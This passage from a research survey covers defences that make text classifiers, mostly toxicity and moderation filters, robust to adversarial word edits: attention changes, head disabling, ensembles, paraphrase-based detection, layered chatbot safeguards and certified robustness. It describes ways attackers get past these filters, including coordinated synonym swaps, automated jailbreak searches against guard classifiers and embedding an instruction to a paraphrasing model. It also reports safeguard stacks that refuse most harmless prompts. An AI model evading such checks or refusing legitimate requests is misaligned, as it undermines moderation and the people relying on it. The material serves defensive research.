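An attacker might also exploit the limits of the outlier-resistant average, which works while the altered tokens are a minority. In a simulation with artificial data, Hou and colleagues made up to 45% of the points outliers, and the MCP average stayed closest to the true centre. But if tokens with more than half of the attention move together, the unaltered tokens become the outliers, and the method may discard them. An attacker could also choose several synonyms that each shift the values moderately in the same direction, so that none lies far enough out to lose its weight.

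The published tests include attacks on many words, but not attacks that choose substitutes to agree with one another. With ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, ProAttention's advantage under TextFooler grew from 3 points when the attacker could change 10% of the words to 23 points at 40%. TextFooler searches for substitutes word by word, so its changes may remain scattered even when there are many of them, and the result doesn't rule out that many coordinated changes would weaken the defence.

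In toxicity detection, a mechanism that discounts unusual tokens might discount the evidence the classifier needs, because a single slur in a long, polite comment may be the outlier. Hou and colleagues tested the method on news topics, film reviews and sentence pairs, where several words usually indicate the right answer. A moderation team would need to check it on brief insults inside ordinary text before relying on it.

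### Disturbing attention during training

Developers can also leave the attention formula unchanged and train the model to tolerate errors in attention. In *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020), Kitada and Iyatomi applied adversarial training to the attention mechanism instead of the word embeddings. They expected this to work better than perturbing embeddings, and found it less sensitive to perturbation size.

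The models were recurrent networks with an attention layer, not transformers. The training aimed to make them robust to disturbed attention rather than to reworded text. Replacing a word with a synonym changes both the values and the attention weights, in a way that depends on the word, so training on altered weights alone may miss some of the effect.

Liong and colleagues provide evidence more relevant to transformers. Their method, S-Attend, smooths the model's response by disturbing the structure of its attention during training. It needs less computation than adversarial training because it does not search for the most harmful disturbance. They report that it protects against several text attacks about as well as adversarial training does. If the result holds for other models and attacks, much of the benefit of adversarial training may come from making a model less dependent on particular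 connections between words, rather than from training it on the most harmful disturbances.

### Switching off vulnerable heads

A more targeted repair is to find and disable the attention heads through which an attack works. Furniturewala and Zubiaga did this for toxicity classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa. They set the output of each of the 144 heads to zero in turn and measured the loss on texts that had already fooled the model. If the loss fell, the head had contributed to the attack's success.

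Furniturewala and Zubiaga used two datasets: ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, and a collection of human-written comments released by Jigsaw. For the RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw's comments, disabling one head in the sixth layer raised accuracy on the attacked texts from almost zero to about 70%. For BERT, disabling a head in the ninth layer raised it to about 50%. The same two heads were the most vulnerable on ToxiGen, but disabling them recovered only about 24%. When the researchers chose heads using half of the attacked texts and tested them on the other half, the results differed by less than one percentage point.

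They then compared disabling the two most vulnerable attention heads with adversarial training, which used a single gradient step on the embeddings, and with adding attacked texts to the training data. The table gives RoBERTa's percentage accuracy on ordinary and attacked texts.

| Defence | Jigsaw, clean | Jigsaw, attacked | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 0.0 | 86.2 | 0.0 |
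| Two heads disabled | 93.9 | 73.1 | 85.5 | 29.8 |
| Adversarial training | 94.9 | 69.0 | 86.9 | 38.7 |
| Attacked texts added | 83.6 | 59.1 | 86.5 | 58.9 |

On Jigsaw's comments, disabling two attention heads seems to be the best choice, since it requires no training and loses almost no clean accuracy. The adversarially trained model was also unstable, with accuracy on attacked texts peaking at 69.0% after one pass through the data and falling to 12.4% after the next. On ToxiGen, adding attacked texts to the training data was clearly better. Furniturewala and Zubiaga explain that the Jigsaw models rely heavily on one head, which the attack exploits, while the ToxiGen models rely on many.

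The result for Jigsaw's comments is much less attractive given which texts the repair corrected. Only 7.9% of the comments chosen for attack were toxic, so most of the possible attacks made a harmless comment look toxic. Moderation teams usually worry more about toxic comments that look harmless. The disabled head also turned out to detect toxic language, so disabling it makes the model less likely to call anything toxic, which corrects false alarms but lets more abuse through.

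The effect of disabling the two heads depended on the mixture of comments. When 10% of the unaltered comments were toxic, it lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.7 points, and when 90% were toxic, by 36.9 points. These figures imply that the repaired model caught about 41 percentage points less of the toxic comments and was about 3 points more accurate on harmless ones, so the repair would probably make it easier to get an insult past the filter. Overall clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 points because toxic comments were rare in the test set.

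Even the recovered accuracy may be an overestimate, because the attacked texts were made for the original model and nobody searched for new alterations after the heads were disabled. Shen and colleagues found that a second model trained on the same data can resist around half of such texts with no defence.

The method may have more promise for guard classifiers based on large language models. Furniturewala and Zubiaga applied it to Llama Guard 2, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters and 1,024 heads. A white-box attack succeeded on 80.5% of ToxiGen texts, and disabling one head in an early layer recovered 37.3 points of accuracy on the attacked texts. In the Jigsaw models, the head that the attack exploited also mattered most for ordinary classification. In Llama Guard 2, none of the ten most vulnerable heads was among the ten most useful, so disabling a vulnerable head might do less damage.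 Furniturewala and Zubiaga have not yet measured how disabling a head affects clean accuracy, which the Jigsaw results show should be measured separately for toxic and harmless texts.

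## Experiments on ensembles

An ensemble helps less when its members err on the same texts, so most experiments on ensembles are designed to measure or reduce these shared errors.

### Ways to combine several scores

Suppose three toxicity detectors give a comment scores of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.90, and the threshold is 0.5. In majority voting, each detector's label counts as one vote, so the comment passes by two votes to one. Averaging gives 0.58, which labels the comment toxic because the third score is so high. A weighted combination multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. An operator who distrusts the third detector might use weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which give 0.47, so the comment passes. The operator can fix the weights in advance or have a program compute new ones for each text.

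Ensembles that guard chatbots often block a message if any member flags it. An attacker then has to get past every member, but false alarms add up. If five members each wrongly flag 2% of harmless messages, independently of one another, the ensemble blocks 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of harmless messages.

### What independent errors are worth

Suppose each of five models misjudges 30% of attacked texts, and the models err independently. A majority vote fails when at least three models are wrong. The chance that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 0.132, because there are ten ways to choose three models out of five. The chance is 0.028 for exactly four and 0.002 for all five. The vote therefore fails on about 16% of texts, roughly half the rate of a single model.

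If the five models always err on the same texts, the vote is wrong on 30% of all texts, the same as a single model. Voting can also increase errors when each model is wrong more than half the time. If each of the five models independently misjudges 60% of texts, the majority is wrong on about 68%, and with 25 such models it is wrong on about 85%. In the experiments, attacks such as TextFooler often push an undefended model's error rate well above one half.

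The arithmetic also assumes that nobody chose the text to mislead the ensemble. An attacker who can query the whole ensemble will search for an edit that misleads it, and may find one even if the members are rarely wrong together on texts designed to fool a single model.

### Whether one text misleads several models

An attacker who refines a text on a private model needs it to mislead the real filter as well. In a test on IMDB film reviews, the TextFooler attack misled a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns of neighbouring words, on every review that the network had classified correctly. The same altered reviews misled two other classifiers far less often. An LSTM still classified 84.9% of them correctly, and BERT 90.2%.

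*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) misreports the same two figures as attack success rates, which would mean that the attack transferred almost perfectly. They are the accuracies of the other two models in the original experiment. BERT did almost as well on these reviews as on unaltered ones, where it was 90.9% accurate. The CNN failed on all of the altered reviews, but a majority vote of the three models would have failed on between 15% and 25% of them, depending on how much the errors of the LSTM and BERT overlapped.

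Adversarial texts transfer better between models in other settings. In tests of judging whether one sentence follows from another, texts built against BERT cut the accuracy of two older models from about 85% to between 55% and 58%. In Shen and colleagues' test with Amazon reviews, about half of the texts that misled one model also misled a second.

Models share errors partly because they learn from the same data. If "dreadful" is the clearest sign of an insult in the training data, every model trained on that data will probably rely on it, and replacing the word will make all of them less likely to label the comment toxic. Models that start from similar pre-training also tend to have similar gaps in their vocabulary. And some texts are hard to classify, such as a sarcastic comment with no rude words.

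### Training members to rely on different words

An ordinary ensemble often consists of several copies of one design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. The copies usually rely on much the same words. Diversity training adds a term to the loss that penalises similarity between members.

One version of the penalty compares the members' gradients with respect to the word embeddings, since members with similar gradients are vulnerable to the same edit. It uses cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. In a two-dimensional example, the gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96, so an edit that harms one member almost certainly harms the other. The gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a similarity of 0, so a small edit in the direction that most harms one member leaves the other's error nearly unchanged. Training with the penalty moves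 the members towards the second case.

Another version, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), makes the members differ in the probabilities they assign to labels other than the most probable one. With two labels there is only one such probability, so the method has little to vary.

*SHIELD* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) compared ADP and the gradient version with an ordinary ensemble of five recurrent networks, using three datasets (film reviews, hate speech and clickbait headlines) and three attacks (TextFooler, DeepWordBug and PWWS). A single recurrent network averaged 27% accuracy under attack, the ordinary ensemble 24%, ADP 28% and the gradient version 36%. In the same tests with CNNs, a single network averaged 24%, ADP 21% and the gradient version 37%.

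The ordinary ensemble's failure is unsurprising, because its members were wrong on most attacked texts and the attacker could query the ensemble directly. Ordinary ensembles can help in other settings, though. On clickbait headlines attacked with PWWS, an ordinary ensemble of CNNs raised accuracy from 57% to 78%. ADP's weak result may be partly due to two of the three datasets having only two labels.

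### SHIELD: random heads on a single model

Five full copies of a large model need five times the memory. Le and colleagues' own method, SHIELD, keeps one trained model and replaces only its last layer with five prediction heads. The earlier layers stay fixed and condense the text into a list of numbers, *f*, as before. Each head is a small network that turns *f* into a score for every label. The final score is the average over the heads of

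*α*ⱼ × *w*ⱼ × *y*ⱼ

Here *y*ⱼ is the score from head *j*, and *w*ⱼ is a weight that depends on the text, because a trained formula computes it from *f* and all the heads' scores. The last factor, *α*ⱼ, is a partly random share. To compute it, SHIELD adds random noise to each *w*ⱼ, divides the result by a number called the temperature, and applies softmax so that the shares add up to 1.

Suppose three heads have weights of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.3, and the noise adds 0.1, 0.6 and −0.2. The totals are 1.3, 1.6 and 0.1. With a temperature of 0.1, the second head receives a 95% share and the first receives 5%. If the noise on the next query is 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the totals become 1.7, 0.7 and 0.5, and the first head receives almost everything.

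Switching between heads disrupts the search loop that most black-box attacks follow. After an edit, the score may have moved only because a different head took over, so the attacker may keep a useless edit or discard a good one. The defence also needs the heads to disagree, so during training a search procedure chooses one, two or three hidden layers for each head, and a penalty pushes the heads' gradients apart, as in diversity training.

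Le and colleagues ran 14 black-box attacks on four kinds of model (a recurrent network, a CNN, BERT and RoBERTa) on the three datasets. SHIELD raised accuracy under attack in 154 of the 168 combinations. Averaged over the 14 attacks, the relative gains ranged from 15% to 70%, but the absolute gains were smaller. The 70% gain, for RoBERTa on film reviews, was a rise from 27% to 46%, so the model still misjudged more than half of the attacked reviews. Clickbait results were much better, with BERT's average accuracy rising from 65% to 88%. Performance on unaltered text hardly changed.

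The next table gives average accuracy in percent over the three attacks used for comparing defences.

| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 21 |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 45 | 44 |
| SHIELD | 58 | 62 |

On recurrent networks, SHIELD scored 54%, compared with 36% for the better form of diversity training. It added about 8% to BERT's parameters, whereas an ensemble of five adds 400%, and it ran about three times as fast as the ensembles with diversity training. Le and colleagues lacked the memory to train ensembles of BERT or RoBERTa, so they showed SHIELD's advantage over full ensembles only on older and smaller networks. The comparison slightly favours SHIELD because they chose its temperature by testing it against TextFooler and DeepWordBug, two of the three attacks in the table.

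Randomness accounts for only part of SHIELD's benefit. In tests of its components on RoBERTa, average accuracy under the three attacks was 21% with no defence, 36% with random weights alone, 43% with varied heads alone and 62% with both. An attacker who got around the randomness might therefore still find the model somewhat harder to fool than the original.

Le and colleagues argue that repeating a query gives the attacker no new information, because a low temperature fixes the ranking of the heads for a given text. But their formula adds the noise before dividing by the temperature, so the noise can reorder heads whose weights are close, as in the example above. An attacker might then recover a steadier signal by averaging the answers to several identical queries, though this requires more queries.

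### Choosing members at random

*HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole models. The system trains ten networks, picks four at random for each input and takes a majority vote, breaking ties at random. There are 210 possible groups of four, so an attacker can't know which models will classify a given message. Tahayori and colleagues report that this outperformed both single models and the older method of choosing one model at random, on data that included tweets labelled by sentiment. They also tested attacks that corrupt the training data.

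The value of the random choice depends on what the attacker does. In the tests, the attacker built each input to mislead four of the ten models. Suppose the input misleads only those four and there are two possible labels. Of the 210 possible groups of four models, 25 contain at least three misled models and give the wrong label, while 90 contain exactly two and produce a tie. Counting half the ties as successes, the attack succeeds 25/210 + ½ × 90/210, or one third, of the time. It would always succeed against a fixed group of those four models, but a vote of all ten would always give the right label, by six to four. Random selection therefore takes less computation than running every model but gives less protection against this attacker.

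The study provides limited evidence about text because it converted the tweets to embeddings and mostly used attacks developed for images. The altered inputs may not correspond to any text a person could type.

### ARHOCD: rewriting the text and weighing the verdicts

ARHOCD, which Chai and colleagues designed to detect hate speech, rumours and extremist posts, combines an ensemble with a language model that rewrites the input. They reason that an attacker must preserve a message's meaning, so a paraphrase should still reveal it. The original wording may mislead a detector because the attacker searched for wording that would, but the paraphrase did not come from that search.

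The system first prompts LLaMA, an open model, to rephrase the text several times. The prompt includes a warning that the text may contain misspellings, swapped synonyms or rephrased sentences. Chai and colleagues chose an open model because many commercial ones refuse to rewrite harmful content. Five detectors (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and the related XLNet) then score the original and every rephrasing. The scores form a table with a row for each detector and a column for each version of the text.

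A small example with two detectors and two rephrasings shows the benefit.

| | Original | Rephrasing 1 | Rephrasing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Detector B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Both detectors misjudge the original, so an ordinary ensemble would let it through. The average of all six scores is 0.63, above a threshold of 0.5. Chai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often such averaging gives the right answer, under assumptions about the scores.

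ARHOCD doesn't weight the scores equally. It starts from two rules of thumb: trust a version of the text less if the detectors disagree about it, and trust a detector less if its scores vary between versions that mean the same thing. For each score, the starting value for the logarithm of its weight is

e^(−*αu*) + e^(−*βv*)

where *u* is the variance of the detectors' scores for that version, *v* is the variance of that detector's scores across versions, and *α* and *β* are positive constants. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so typical starting weights differ by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, and no score loses its influence completely.

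One weakness of the rules is that the first gives a high weight to a text that misleads every detector, because such a text produces little disagreement. In the example, the detectors nearly agree about the original text, and both are wrong. ARHOCD uses the rules only to set the starting weights. A small network with attention layers then takes the rows and columns of the table as input and learns from labelled examples to adjust the weights, with a penalty for moving them too far from their starting values.

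Adversarial training then strengthens both parts. The program alters the training texts with existing attacks, updates the detectors while the weighting network stays fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. The two parts train on separate sets of texts, because the detectors would look more reliable than they are if they were judged on texts they had already trained on.

### What ARHOCD gained from each part

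The main experiments used PHEME, a collection of 6,425 tweets about news events that journalists labelled as rumours or not. The other datasets were ETHOS, with 998 comments labelled for hate speech, and 10,319 posts from a white supremacist forum. The first experiment left out the learned weights and averaged the scores. The table gives attack success rates in percent on PHEME for four attacks: DeepWordBug; a stricter version of TextFooler; TREPAT, which takes its edits from a language model's paraphrases; and ExplainDrive, which finds the most influential words and alters them in several ways.

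| Defence | DeepWordBug | Strict TextFooler | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 56.9 | 58.3 | 43.6 | 75.0 |
| BERT, adversarial training | 50.6 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 63.4 |
| BERT, text cleaned by a language model | 19.4 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 34.5 |
| BERT, averaged over rephrasings | 16.0 | 16.4 | 23.3 | 31.9 |
| Five detectors, lowest uncertainty chosen | 17.1 | 16.0 | 24.4 | 21.9 |
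| Five detectors, averaged over rephrasings | 12.1 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Rephrasing produced most of the improvement. Averaging over rephrasings cut the success rate of ExplainDrive against BERT from 75% to 32%, and using five detectors cut it further to 20%. A simpler method, where a language model tries to clean the text before BERT classifies it, did nearly as well as averaging over rephrasings, and better against TREPAT.

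In the second experiment, Chai and colleagues compared the full ARHOCD system with rivals that had been given comparable additions, including the same five detectors. This made the comparison fairer, and the remaining differences were small. Against ExplainDrive, an attack not used in training, ARHOCD's accuracy was 82.9%. The strongest rival, according to the paper, trains on blends of original and attacked texts, and its accuracy was 82.1%. The attack succeeded 13.2% of the time against ARHOCD and 15.4% against that rival.

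Removing one part at a time shows where the accuracy comes from. The next table gives accuracy under attack in percent on PHEME.

| Version of ARHOCD | Attacks used in training | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.6 | 82.9 |
| One detector only (RoBERTa, the best) | 78.9 | 69.2 |
| No adversarial training | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| Adversarial training of detectors only | 84.2 | 82.5 |
| Fixed weights | 84.6 | 81.7 |
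| Starting weights without learning | 85.0 | 82.4 |

Using five detectors instead of one made by far the largest difference, especially against the new attack, where it added nearly 14 points. The gain was large even though all five are transformers of the same generation, trained on the same tweets. Adversarial training added about 4 points. The weighting network added only about 1 point over fixed weights, and roughly half of that remained when the system used the starting weights with no learning. A team with limited resources could probably leave out the weighting network and keep most of the benefit.

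None of the four attacks tested was designed with the rewriting step in mind. A commenter might include an instruction for the language model to produce harmless paraphrases, or write something whose harm depends on exact wording, such as a coded slur that a paraphrase would lose.

Chai and colleagues found the running time practical for real-world use, but the system needs far more computation than an ordinary filter. With *N* rephrasings, a language model must write *N* new texts for every comment, and the detectors must run 5 × (*N* + 1) times, or 55 times if *N* is 10. They found that more rephrasings and more detectors both improved accuracy, so the operator has to balance protection against computation. The operator can reduce the computation needed for training by keeping existing detectors unchanged and training only the weighting network, but this loses some accuracy.

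### Several guards around one chatbot

Developers commonly protect a chatbot with several safeguards, on the theory that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that nobody had measured whether this holds for any pair of them. If an attack succeeds only when it gets past two safeguards that read the same prompt, its success rate is

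*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which attacks get past each safeguard, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. If both rates are 30%, the attack succeeds 9% of the time when *ρ* is 0, 22% when *ρ* is 0.62 and 30% when *ρ* is 1. A second safeguard still helps when the errors are correlated, but less than its separate results suggest.

Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around the chatbot Vicuna-7B, which is fairly easy to attack. The safeguards included a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters, a filter for unlikely sequences of words, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and two probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal representations instead of the text. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers ran an automated search against each safeguard separately to find a prompt that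 got past it.

The search tended to succeed on the same requests whichever safeguard it faced, so the safeguards were not independent. However, two separate runs of the search against Vicuna with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and this explained 71% of the association between safeguards, excluding the guard classifier. The experiment therefore can't show that the safeguards' designs share a flaw. These correlations also can't be used directly in the formula, which concerns a single prompt, because the search wrote a different prompt for each safeguard.

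The stack depended heavily on the guard classifier, which cut the attack's success rate from 74% with no safeguard to 3%. Voting over slightly misspelt copies of the prompt reduced it to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. The guard classifier was less reliable when a language model rewrote the prompts, and 19% of those attacks got past it with a thirtieth of the search budget.

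The full stack of safeguards also refused more harmless prompts than expected. Combining the safeguards' separate results gave a predicted refusal rate of 60%, but the actual rate was 83%.

### Whether shared data or a shared base model limits the gain

Apart from the two probes, the trained safeguards in that stack shared no training data. But they all operated on the same chatbot, which Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest may be a common source of failure. Other experiments also indicate that separate training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for useful variety.

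In a 2026 sequel to *Constitutional Classifiers*, developers combined guard classifiers trained on the same kind of data. Combining two text classifiers improved robustness modestly. Combining one of them with a probe improved it more, and their scores were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers. The probe uses different evidence, which seems to have mattered more than the shared training data.

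Combining different base models can also help, but the measured benefit is small. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) built harmful-content detectors on the internal representations of four open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. The best combination, two Qwen models and a Llama model, had an average F1 score of 87.7%, compared with 86.7% for the best single detector. Cross-family combinations tended to beat same-family pairs. However, there was little room for improvement, and the comparison measured general detection, not resistance to an attacker who targets the ensemble.

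Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per item. To express how much independent information a panel contains, Kohli used the formula

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

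where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18, so the panel was worth about two independent votes. Adding judges without reducing the correlation can never raise the figure above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. Applied to human annotators, the same measure gave between 4.0 and 5.8.

On the main dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, it would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item on average. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when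 given the correct answers, which fits the small benefit of ARHOCD's weighting network.

Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the gap in Kohli's main analysis, compared with 71% of the association in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of safeguards. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, while Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it by how easily attacks succeeded against the undefended chatbot. Items that are hard for language models need not be hard for people, so Kohli's measure would miss a weakness that all the models share.

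These judges were not facing an attacker, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the figure of two votes may not apply to moderation. The result still undermines the assumption that guards from different suppliers provide independent checks. A moderation team would need to measure how often its own guards fail on the same attacked texts.

### Higher robustness through more refusals

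Some combinations of defences look stronger partly because they refuse more requests. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) divides defences into those that make a model more cautious about everything and those that help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Most combinations stopped more attacks than single defences did. Combining defences of the first kind made the model safer but less helpful, while combinations that helped it tell requests apart preserved more of its helpfulness.

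The same problem affects the results of Abouzaid and colleagues, who combined three defended versions of Llama-3-8B. One refuses when its next-word prediction is too uncertain, another is trained to admit when it is unsure, and the third removes the dominant pattern from the model's internal representations. A small network either picks one version for each input or blends their predictions. In fact-checking under attack, picking a version for each input gave 89.4% accuracy, blending gave 77.4%, and the best version alone gave 76.3%.

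The first two figures count only the texts that the system answered, and the system that picked one version refused 81% of the attacked texts. It therefore answered only about 17% of the attacked texts correctly, whereas the best single version answered all of them and was right on 76%. Refusing a suspicious prompt can be the right outcome for a chatbot, but a platform that has to decide whether comments stay up would have to send the refused 81% to a moderator or apply some default rule.

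## What can be proved about robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change in a stated set alters the model's label for a given input, whereas a failed attack does not rule out such a change.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how misleading failed attacks can be as evidence of robustness. They allowed up to three typing errors per sentence, each replacing a letter with an adjacent one on the keyboard, and tried every permitted combination on small networks that classify sentences from film reviews. The sentence "You've seen them a million times" has 2,951 combinations, and the most for any sentence was about 1.4 million. The table gives accuracy in percent.

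| Training | Clean | Under the HotFlip attack | Under every permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Designed for certification | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

The adversarially trained network withstood HotFlip on 74.9% of sentences, but some other combination of errors changed the label for about two-thirds of those. The gap was much smaller for synonyms, where no sentence had more than 5,136 permitted versions. The network withstood HotFlip on 76.8% of sentences and withstood every permitted version on 74.6%.

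Nobody can try every version of a longer text. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, calculated that the median IMDB film review has 10^31 versions if every word may change to a similar one. Certification methods therefore compute a bound that covers all the versions at once. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that a model classifies correctly and for which the bound rules out a change of label. The true share of robust texts is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

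### Boxes around words

Interval bound propagation starts by enclosing the embeddings of a word and its permitted substitutes in a box. In the earlier toy example, "dreadful" was at (1.0, 0.5), "awful" at (0.4, 0.8) and "terrible" at (1.2, 1.0). In the smallest box that contains all three, the first number, *a*, runs from 0.4 to 1.2 and the second, *b*, from 0.5 to 1.0.

Suppose a layer computes *z* = 2*a* + *b* − 0.5, and the classifier labels the word toxic if *z* is above 0. Both weights are positive, so the lowest *z* in the box is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.8, where *a* and *b* are both lowest. Every point in the box therefore gives a positive *z*, which proves that no choice among the three words changes the label.

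The method can also fail to certify a robust classifier. If the layer computes *z* = 3*a* − 4*b* + 2.5, the smallest *a* and the largest *b* give the lowest value, 1.2 − 4 + 2.5 = −0.3, so the method gives no certificate. Yet the three words give 3.5, 0.5 and 2.1, all of which count as toxic. The negative value comes from a corner of the box, (0.4, 1.0), where there is no word. The convex hull of the three words, the region used in ASCC's training, excludes that corner, but hulls are hard to propagate through many layers. Huang and colleagues use a hull for the first layer, where checking its corners is enough, and boxes after that.

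In a deeper network, the lowest and highest outputs of one layer form the input box for the next. Jia and colleagues worked out the rules for the operations that text models need, such as multiplication and softmax. They trained networks to minimise the upper bound on the loss, which makes the boxes tighter and the model more robust. The table gives their results, in percent, for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The genetic attack keeps a collection of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and combines them.

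| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Randomly altered reviews added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Minimising the bound | 75.0 | 74.2 |

For the last network, the true share of robust reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%, a narrow range given the number of versions. The 0.3% in the row above is a poor measure of that network's robustness, because the bounds are very loose for models not trained to tighten them. Computing all 1,000 certificates took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours. The main drawback was that clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Training also took two to four times as long as usual.

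A simpler way to guarantee robustness to synonym swaps would be to give all synonyms the same embedding, so that swapping them has no effect. But Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms would then merge 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one group that included both "good" and "bad".

### Why the boxes fail in large transformers

Interval propagation bounds each number separately, so it loses the connections between them. Suppose three words have attention scores that can each lie anywhere from 0 to 1. A word's attention weight is highest, at 0.58, when its own score is 1 and the others are 0. Interval propagation gives all three weights this upper limit, so the next layer's bounds must cover weights that total 1.73, although real attention weights always add up to 1. Each further layer adds more impossible combinations.

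Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen with depth and tested only shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers and gave no usable result for BERT, which has 12 layers.

### Voting over random copies

Randomised smoothing works without examining the network's internals. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and returns the most common label. An attacker's edit affects only some of the copies, so it can't change the result if the majority is large enough.

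In *SAFER* (2020), Ye, Gong and Liu make many copies of a text, replacing every word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 similar words, and label the text by a majority vote across the copies. If an attacker swaps "dreadful" for "awful", the replacement is drawn from a different but overlapping set. If the two sets share 90 of their 100 words, the swap can change at most 10% of the votes, and two such swaps can change at most 1 − 0.9², or 19%. After two swaps, a vote of 75% to 25% would be 56% to 44% at worst, so the label would not change.

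With BERT, this method certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews even if an attacker could swap every word. TextFooler had cut an ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1% on the same dataset. On Amazon reviews, the method certified a much lower 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for interval bounds. The size of the word sets involves a trade-off. For a convolutional network on IMDB, sets of 20 words gave 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. With 100 words the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with 1,000 words both fell below 68%.

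SAFER's guarantee holds only if the attacker's substitutes come from the defender's synonym table. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed this condition with RanMASK, which hides words instead of replacing them.

Suppose a news item has 40 words, and each copy hides all but four at random. If an attacker changes two words, a copy is unaffected when its four visible words all come from the other 38. This has probability (36 × 35)/(40 × 39), or 0.81, so the attacker can change at most 19% of the votes. If 95% of the copies voted for "sport" before the attack, at least 76% still do. Changing five words affects up to 43% of the votes and leaves at least 52% for "sport". Changing six affects up to 49%, which could reduce the share to 46%. The certificate therefore covers changes to any five words, whatever the attacker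 replaces them with, including misspellings.

The program can't classify every possible copy, so it estimates the vote from a sample. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the label and 5,000 more to certify it with 95% confidence. On AG News, the program certified more than half of the items against any change to five words when it hid 90% of the words. At that setting, its accuracy on unaltered items was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% when it hid only 40%.

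On single sentences from film reviews, the best result was two words, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% with light masking to 83.3% with heavy masking. Zeng and colleagues explain that a sentence's sentiment may depend on one word, such as "love", which heavy masking hides in most copies. A comment that is offensive because of a single slur would presumably cause the same problem.

RanMASK's certificates also rely on an approximation. An affected copy takes a vote from the correct label only if it had voted for that label before, so Zeng and colleagues multiply the affected share by an estimate of how often this happens, averaged over all copies. But copies that show the most revealing words probably vote correctly more often than average, and an attacker would choose those words, so the certificates may slightly overstate robustness. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) ran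 RanMASK on AG News with 95% of the words hidden and got a median certificate of four words, instead of the five originally reported.

### Inserted and deleted words

RanMASK's certificate holds only if the text keeps its length, so inserting a single word voids it. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended smoothing to insertion, deletion and reordering by treating them as changes to the words' embeddings and positions. Its certified accuracy, averaged over the best settings for each model, dataset and type of edit, was 90.2%, compared with 91.2% accuracy for the ordinary models.

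That figure doesn't show how large a change the certificates cover. For insertions, the method measures the size of a change as distance in the embedding space. At one certified distance, a BERT model could withstand about 53% of random insertions chosen from a word's five nearest neighbours, but 11% of those chosen from its 50 nearest. *CERT-ED* argues that Text-CRS guarantees nothing for texts longer than two words if edits are counted in whole words. Text-CRS also needs 100,000 copies of each text to estimate the vote.

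The method in *CERT-ED* deletes words at random instead of masking them. At a deletion rate of 90%, a copy has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of losing all five altered words. Such a copy is the same as one made from the original text, so at most 41% of the votes can change, and a label with 95% of the votes keeps its majority. The paper proves that the same limit applies to any mixture of five insertions, deletions and substitutions. The table shows results for RoBERTa at the deletion rate that the paper highlights for each dataset. The last column gives the number of edits for which at least half of the texts have a certificate.

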